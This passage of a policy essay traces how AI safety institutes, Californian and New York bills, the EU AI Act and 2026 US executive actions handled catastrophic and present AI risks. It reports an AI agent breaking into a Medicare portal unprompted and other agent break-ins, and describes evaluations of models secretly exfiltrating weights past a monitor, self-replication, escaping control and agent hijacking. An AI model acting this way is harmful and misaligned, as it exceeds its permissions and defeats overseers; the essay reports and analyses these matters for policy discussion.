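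The hosts' own interests also partly explain why the summits' focus shifted. India had good reason to ask for cheaper access to AI, since most of the leading models and chips belong to companies elsewhere. France has plenty of nuclear electricity and a leading AI company. Both could prefer other subjects without rejecting the cautionary narrative. Those interests are a weaker explanation for the abandoned thresholds, because ministers had already agreed to work on them.

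### What the British institute kept

In 2023 DSIT, the British science and technology department, expected the new institute's first tests to cover four areas: model abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". The department also suggested that researchers might look for bias in training data and help the public report harms.

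The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, technology secretary Peter Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In the same announcement, the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the defence ministry's scientists.

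The word "security" changed meaning in the process. In the founding paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems against attackers, and the institute's scope included both safety and security. Kyle used "security" mainly to mean protecting the country against people who might use AI for weapons, hacking, fraud or child sexual abuse.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the work on bias would go to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government competition, and to a programme to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. He gave no budget for either. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with these harms.

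The institute may have lost more from its written remit than from its research. Its first published results from testing language models, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, agents, and ways around safeguards. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, therefore had some grounds for saying that it had focused on security from the start. But outsiders can hold an institution to a written remit, and after February 2025 they could no longer complain that the institute was neglecting a duty to study discrimination.

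After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science that could help weapon-makers, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None is about bias. The last two continue part of the institute's earlier work on society, including manipulation, and the institute has since published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

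Loss of control stayed on the agenda under the name "autonomous systems". The agenda describes 50 tasks for measuring whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, researchers test whether an AI system can secretly take a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while doing a legitimate job that another AI system monitors. The team also studies whether models would try to cause catastrophic harm or permanently escape human control. Ministers described much the same fears in Seoul but left them out of the New Delhi declaration. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

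The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "security" often implies an adversary, while "safety" also covers things that go wrong without one. This distinction helps explain why fraud committed with chatbots stayed within the remit but racial bias in hiring programs, which may involve no adversary, was dropped. Loss of control can also happen without anyone intending it, so by that reasoning it should have been dropped too. Kyle kept it, citing an international scientific report and arguing that Britain could not ignore risks that came "from the models themselves".

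### Money and staff

The government's spending plans suggest it intended the institute to carry on much as before. DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, and described the later sums as enough to "maintain current operations". In 2026, the AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders then included a former chief AI officer of GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency) and a former head of governance at OpenAI, and Hogarth was still its chair.

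The larger change came 20 months after the renaming. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, a 50% increase on the £240 million it had planned for the four years to 2030. It also announced £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new AI laboratory, and £130 million for two cybersecurity projects. Ministers said Britain could gain the economic benefits of AI only if it could withstand such attacks. Like Albanese after the Medicare breach, they presented protection as a way to secure growth.

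The word "security" probably made that argument easier. But a government might have provided the money under either name, because AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems during the summer.

### What the American centre does instead

The American institute was smaller and had a less secure position. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023), the United States announced it at Bletchley Park as a body to evaluate the most advanced models. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also asked it to develop standards for identifying AI-generated content. It began with a budget of around $10 million. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and it tested both companies' models with its British counterpart.

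President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order on AI that had shaped much of the institute's work. In March, *Wired* reported that scientists cooperating with the institute had received new terms that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name in June, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the testing for dangers to national security. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and the examples included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control. By contrast, the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 acted on a risk they admitted nobody had demonstrated.

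Lutnick also gave the centre two tasks that had little to do with its original purpose. It would look for security flaws and hostile influence in foreign AI systems, and it would defend American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

The centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that autumn, continued the old institute's work on agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an agent from its task. In one test, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American models. The evaluators also did something new and counted how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. So the centre did measure political bias in a rival country's products, but not discrimination against job applicants or defendants.

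In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an industry-led American initiative on standards for AI agents. Such standards could make agents safer, but they also help companies sell them.

### New agendas or protective labels?

Critics of the British renaming thought the institute had a new agenda. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treats the partnership with defence scientists as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to military uses of AI, and warns that the most advanced models could endanger national security because attackers can exploit their flaws. The criminal misuse team also supports this reading, as does the explicit exclusion of bias, which ministers had no need to announce if they only wanted a safer name.

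The other reading is that the word "security" protected existing work from people who disliked "safety". The main danger was Donald Trump's administration, since British ministers had no quarrel with their own institute. The institute depends on companies, most of them American, to let it test models before release, and it would have been much less useful if Washington had discouraged them from doing so. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's words about growth closely resembled the new American position.

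The promise not to focus on freedom of speech also suggests an American audience. The founding paper never mentions freedom of speech, but Republicans often accused misinformation researchers of censorship. Kyle, however, said the new name was chosen because it matched what the public expected of such a body. The timing and wording make American influence plausible but don't prove it.

The protective reading fits the research on loss of control well, since that research stayed on the agenda and kept producing results even though "security" described it poorly. It does not fit the research on bias. If the institute had only been hiding its work on bias, we might expect that work to reappear under another label, or to return once ministers were ready to spend more on AI risks, but it appears in neither the six research areas nor the security measures of October 2026.

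Both readings are stronger in the United States. The administration was hostile to "AI safety", and the new name probably helped a testing body survive. But the duty to oppose foreign regulation was a real change of agenda and would be hard to explain as camouflage.

The British institute's powers stayed the same under both names. Its founding paper said the institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. By October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) was describing the "delicate path" the institute had to tread as calls for regulation grew louder.

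## Do these narratives decide what is written into AI law?

Britain's institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have gone further and put legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models. These laws cover the dangers that the cautionary narrative emphasises, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Bargaining with the industry has done more than that narrative to shape what companies must do about them.

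### Two Californian bills compared

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills on catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with SB 53 as signed, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full.

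| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100m | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500m in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500m of damage from cyberattacks or a model's own criminal conduct | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, in one incident |
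| Testing | Test for such harms before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Liability | Fines of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if a breach causes harm or an imminent threat; damages as well | Fines of up to $1m per violation |
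| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job is to manage safety risks |

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not cause or enable a critical harm, and it let the state's attorney general sue if a breach of that duty hurt someone. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own standard of conduct. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The attorney general can therefore pursue a company that breaks its protocol, but not one that follows a weak protocol.

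The fines differ just as much. Under SB 1047, a first fine for the cheapest model covered could have reached $10 million, and later fines $30 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to them. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a company can be fined for failing to publish a document even if nobody is harmed.

The Medicare breach is a useful test of the reporting rules. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency after its security team recorded the breach. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model did something no user had asked for. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at a statistics portal fell short of that, but it would have had to consider the question quickly. SB 53, which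 was already in force, requires a report on loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but this agent is not known to have done that. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to tell California about the breach.

### From extinction to transparency

Supporters of the first bill openly based their case on the risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis for legislators, opens with a letter in which AI company employees warn of human extinction. It then quotes the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The committee said the bill covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", since the threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train the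 best models of the day.

That gave opponents something easy to attack. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *The Terminator*.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised more practical objections, saying that the state should regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. The second objection mattered most to people who release open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer or stop its owner from removing the safeguards. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. But the duty to take care before release remained, and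 many open-source developers feared it would make sharing models too risky. The cautionary camp thinks open models should be tested before release because nobody can recall them afterward.

Wiener also tried to make the bill sound ordinary. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called it a "commonsense measure" to write into law what large companies had already promised.

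By 2025 supporters mostly talked about transparency. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes three experts whom Newsom had consulted, who praised the law's "trust but verify" approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's new analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), repeated the experts' comparison of AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. That argument depends only on the idea that companies know more about their products than they tell the public, not on a view about superintelligence.

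The second bill, SB 53, had support from more kinds of groups. SB 1047's listed supporters were mostly AI safety organisations and small technology firms, though they included a large service workers' union. SB 53 also gained the support of the state's main labour federation and of children's welfare groups, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

Yet the law still defines danger in the cautionary camp's terms. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and models that evade human control, but not discrimination or job losses. Lawmakers were also addressing present harms, however. In the month before the 2024 veto, the governor had already signed over a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks".

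### Why the second bill became law

Both bills passed the legislature comfortably, so the votes don't explain why the governor treated them differently. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, so he was not rejecting the cautionary narrative. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it wasn't adaptable enough for a technology that changes so fast.

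SB 53 does little to address the complaints about size and adaptability. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a second test of size, the developer's revenue, although the governor's own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation, whereas SB 53 only requires a department to recommend changes to the legislature. If those had been the governor's main concerns, he should have liked SB 53 less than SB 1047.

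The new emphasis on transparency may have helped. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts' report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener to rewrite his bill around it. The report also let the governor present the law as the result of his own inquiry rather than a second attempt at a bill he had vetoed.

But Wiener had settled on transparency by July 2025, and the bill kept getting weaker after that. In that month the privacy committee added compulsory audits. By September, according to the same committee, legislators had made these changes "to address opposition concerns":

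- They removed the audits.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The frame stayed the same throughout those weeks, so it cannot explain the cuts. The experts' advice cannot explain them either, since the experts had stressed independent evaluation in their report.

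Legislators had softened SB 1047 too. In June 2024 the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe and to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The final text asked only for reasonable care and an ordinary signed statement, but the governor still vetoed it. The later law dropped both the duty of care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This seems to be the main reason it was enacted and SB 1047 was not.

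Industry's position shifted as the bill changed from SB 1047 to SB 53. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes its view that parts of the bill were "concerning or ambiguous to us". Anthropic backed SB 53, writing to legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. Other firms could accept SB 53 for the same reason. The committee listed 21 organisations as opposed to SB 1047 in June 2024, including those that wanted amendments, and nine as opposed to SB 53 in September 2025.

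Federal policy had also changed. In the veto message, the governor could point to guidance the American AI Safety Institute was preparing. By September 2025, the Trump administration had turned that institute into CAISI, with different priorities. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, gave the absence of national safety standards as a reason for California to act. That absence probably made him keener to sign something, but it doesn't explain why the bill he signed contained so few requirements.

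Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, describes SB 53 as a compromise among accelerationists, safety advocates and sceptics, and counts its plan for a public computing cluster as the accelerationists' gain. But SB 1047 had included the same plan, so accelerationists gained the removal of duties in 2025, not the cluster.

### New York, and the attempt to override the states

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time that it was tougher than SB 53. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

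Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. This version kept the 72-hour deadline and set up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law's requirements were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the reporting requirements survived better than the penalties.

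Opponents of such laws have also tried to move the decision to Congress. Companies say that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China, and they want federal law to override the states. Even Anthropic told Californian legislators that it would rather have federal rules than a "patchwork". SB 53 similarly overrides local government by cancelling any rules on catastrophic AI risk that Californian cities have made since January 2025, so no city there can regulate these risks at an AI laboratory as Cambridge regulated the work of Harvard's biologists in 1977.

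In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Tran reports that Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, helped organise the opposition by calling the provision a giveaway to Silicon Valley. That argument reached Republicans who had no interest in superintelligence, and others in the party wanted to protect state laws on children's safety. The vote shows that people with different concerns can form a broad coalition when they only need to agree on what to oppose.

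Supporters of a federal override failed again that autumn when they tried to attach one to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. Such an order cannot repeal state laws, but it can discourage legislators from passing them. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* had already listed federal discouragement among the reasons broader state laws had struggled. Gage's guide of September 2026 still said the Tech Right wanted a federal law overriding the states, so Congress had evidently not passed one by then. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House that month is voluntary and can't override state law either.

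### Europe adds powerful models to its law

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 mainly regulated particular uses of AI. It would ban a few, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A program with no set purpose did not fit this scheme. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present harms with influencing the act, and the list of high-risk uses does resemble their agenda.

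Onur Bakiner studied 302 written responses to the draft. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of the study, respondents held conflicting views about what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law. They also disagreed about how far law can or should steer a technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. Many disagreed with the lawmakers about what AI's characteristics implied for regulation. The study is good evidence that Europeans were arguing about frames as well as details, but it can't show which frames changed the law, because the responses came near the start of almost three years of negotiation.

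The largest change during that time was the addition of duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. EU governments first raised the subject in late 2021, and the release of ChatGPT a year later made it much harder to avoid. Groups from rival camps wanted the same amendment. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause, lobbied for it because it feared what very capable models might do. The AI Now Institute supported it in an April 2023 brief, signed by Timnit Gebru, because it thought companies would otherwise push responsibility onto the customers who used their models.

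In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, including the French firm Mistral, resisted binding rules in favor of codes of conduct. The compromise that December created two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though officials may consider other evidence.

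The final EU AI Act was stricter on powerful models than the Commission had planned, but it disappointed many who cared about present harms. IAPP's *Reactions to the newly passed EU AI Act* found that companies generally welcomed it in March 2024, while some civil society groups said it did too little for human rights.

Much still depended on a code of practice that would explain how to comply. CEPA's *Europe's AI Act Stumbles Out of the Gate* reports that officials consulted about 1,000 interested parties and gave them ten days to comment on the first draft. Such a short deadline favours organisations with in-house lawyers, whichever narrative about AI they promote.

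### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

European politicians were by then more worried about falling behind. A report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation, among other things, for Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's main duties by two years. On 19 November the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Supporters avoided the word "deregulation". *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that simplification means more precise rules rather than fewer.

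The AI part of the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table shows how it changed the act's timetable.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First list of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
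| Commission's power to inspect those models and fine their providers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not in the original act | December 2026 |

The delays therefore fell on the parts of the act that deal most directly with discrimination, while the rules on powerful models went ahead. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, to enforce those rules, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

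Practical reasons could explain why the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties on general-purpose models, even if European lawmakers had not come to care more about catastrophe than about bias. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and it is easier to postpone a rule than to withdraw one that companies are obeying. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, so firms could fairly say that they didn't know how to comply. And the high-risk rules affect many European businesses, whereas most of the leading general-purpose models come from a few American and Chinese companies. The firms that wrote in July had asked for a delay to both sets of duties, and they got the delay that mattered to more of them.

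The ban on nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image, went against the general direction. The European Commission had not proposed it. Parliament and the governments added it to the amendments after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children around the New Year of 2026. The ban started applying in December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

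The Grok affair was a focusing event with visible victims and needed little interpretation. Hardly anyone would defend the apps, and banning them cost most European companies nothing, so a politician could support both competitiveness and the ban by voting for one bill. A duty to check hiring software for bias lacks these advantages, because rejected applicants seldom know that a program turned them down.

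### Do large companies want these laws?

Many opponents of AI regulation think the cautionary narrative serves the largest companies. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance, between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from the rules, "bootleggers and Baptists". When American states banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from the lack of legal competition. In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and the big developers are the bootleggers.

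The economics behind this are sound, because much of the cost of complying with a law is about the same for firms of any size. A safety programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The Chamber of Progress argued along these lines in 2024 that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Such critics could also cite Sam Altman, who asked the United States Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models.

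The record mostly suggests that large companies were not behind these laws. If they had been, they should have lobbied for them and tried to make them cover smaller rivals, but they mostly did the reverse. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry to defeat SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon. The association also wanted further changes to SB 53, even after the September cuts. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025.

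The laws also spare small firms. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing covered model. Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but has to publish little more than basic facts about its model. When legislators raised that threshold, they exempted more of the large companies' potential rivals.

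A joint letter of September 2025 fits the theory better. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 exempted small developers. They wanted the law to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. Their argument was reasonable, and the governor's experts had made it too. But the change, which legislators did not accept, would have extended the burden to their members' smaller competitors, as the theory predicts.

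Anthropic is the clearest case of a large developer that wanted one of these laws. It told legislators that without SB 53, companies might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". Anthropic already published safety policies and test results, so it may have wanted to impose the same requirements on rivals that published less. Those rivals are mostly other large developers, since the main duties don't apply to smaller ones. Such a motive wouldn't show that Anthropic invented the danger, because a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want its competitors to take precautions.

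Letters and lists of opponents record what companies asked for, but not what they privately hoped to gain. Talk of catastrophe could still help a developer in ways that don't show up in a bill, for instance by persuading investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful. The companies that warned most strongly about regulatory capture also had interests to protect. Meta was giving away its models when it opposed SB 1047, and a duty of care before release would have threatened that strategy more than it threatened rivals who kept their models private.

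## What happened when both narratives reached the White House in 2026?

No federal law governed the most powerful AI models in 2026, so President Trump's administration dealt with them through executive orders, export controls and agreements with companies. In June it asked developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release. In September the president called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Soon afterwards he signed an accord in which six companies promised to monitor their models' alignment.

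New hacking abilities and a series of break-ins by AI agents explain most of what the government chose to worry about. The accelerationist narrative and the AI companies' interests better explain why the government left the remedy largely to those companies.

### An order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It starts like an accelerationist document, crediting America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then warns of "new national security considerations" and gives officials 60 days to set up two schemes.

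One of the order's two measures is a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early. The order says none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

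The scheme covers a model only on the basis of its hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at breaking into computers. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That suits cases where a criminal directs an agent, but it fits badly with the incident 17 days later, when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal although nobody had asked it to.

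In his August essay for the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller has no doubt that Anthropic's Claude Mythos prompted the order, because the model could find software flaws. In a background note on the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that such models can discover unknown flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. That danger can worry both people who fear losing a race to a rival with such a tool and people who fear losing control of the tool itself. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to protect infrastructure and keep the United States ahead. Access to models before release, which safety advocates had long wanted, thus became part of the effort to win the race.

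Industry seems to have influenced the terms. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. One difference mattered a good deal to developers. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set the limit at 30. Bargaining is a likelier explanation for the change than a fall in the danger from models, since only eleven days separated the two texts.

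OpenAI offered its own plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the same week. The company argued that democratic processes should decide how to govern the most capable systems. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI wanted to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Because OpenAI already had to obey those laws, or soon would, a federal rule based on them probably wouldn't add much to its costs.

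### Ten days from voluntary to compulsory

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls restricted access by foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

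Mueller writes that the department did exactly what the order had ruled out. But the order said only that its own section on frontier models created no licensing power, and the department's authority over exports comes from other laws, though this distinction would have mattered little to a developer whose products had just gone offline. Critics concluded that the June scheme was voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a company that refused to cooperate. They also complained that the hacking tests were secret and that companies couldn't appeal the results.

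The controls fit the race narrative because they sorted users by nationality. That makes sense if the danger is a foreign hacker or a rival government, but it does nothing about a model that acts on its own. Yet the controls led to the withdrawal of two frontier models, which is more than the 2023 letter calling for a pause is known to have achieved.

### Two letters in three days

By July Chinese firms were releasing powerful open models. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese developers were catching up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Some people began to talk of banning open models. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government not to restrict open models. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, but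 Anthropic did not.

Both sides could appeal to the race narrative. One wanted to stop rivals from copying American models, and the other wanted an open ecosystem that would keep America ahead. Each company's products predict its position at least as well as the narrative does. A firm that charges for access to a private model loses business when a free model performs nearly as well, whereas Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind.

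Two days later, 1,324 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors.

The letter's signatories asked the president to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", not to admit a mistake. Mueller takes that work to mean the June order. The managers in Kaplan's study of CommCorp realigned frames in much the same way. But the signatories also recognised that competition discourages any single firm from slowing down, so their plan depended on other countries, including China. This reliance on China and others was much harder to reconcile with the administration's talk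 of a race.

### A resignation and a backlash

The argument reached a far larger audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. His posts had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed developing ways to pace the most advanced work. A week after the resignation, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

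Opponents replied almost at once, calling safety advocates "doomers" and tying them to the "woke left" and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many safety researchers and donors. They also attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, whereas John Quiggin wants liability to restrain AI companies.

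The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the backlash. He is himself an advocate who founded the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared. All nine had been around for a long time, and all became much more common after Coxon resigned.

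Much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with links to the industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups affiliated with the industry, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, which funds some of this advocacy. Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

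This is good evidence that people with a financial interest took part, and weaker evidence that they organised the campaign. Johnston searched for attacks on safety advocates, so his sample can't show whether the advocates' posts were equally concerted. Many critics would have responded to such a widely read resignation without anyone telling them to. A count of tweets also can't show what persuaded the president.

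### The case against the safety groups' money

According to Johnston, the critics mainly claim that fear of AI is a paid influence campaign that promotes left-wing or globalist politics, or protects OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Johnston rejects this but accepts that safety groups are numerous and well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

A more careful version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. Donors and groups close to the safety movement fund research, one of the teams that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and some news coverage of AI. A researcher, an investigator and a reporter who all give the same warning may therefore have like-minded backers. If governments required outside audits, groups with such funding could be among the main candidates to do them. A leading company could also benefit if everyone had to slow down while it was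 ahead.

These points are a reason to check the warnings, but they don't show the warnings are false. AI companies themselves reported many of the break-ins, to their own embarrassment. The employees who signed the July letter work in an industry that has grown rich on fast progress, and donors' grants don't obviously explain why they would ask for slower progress. Johnston replies that the critics have interests too, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint about the safety groups.

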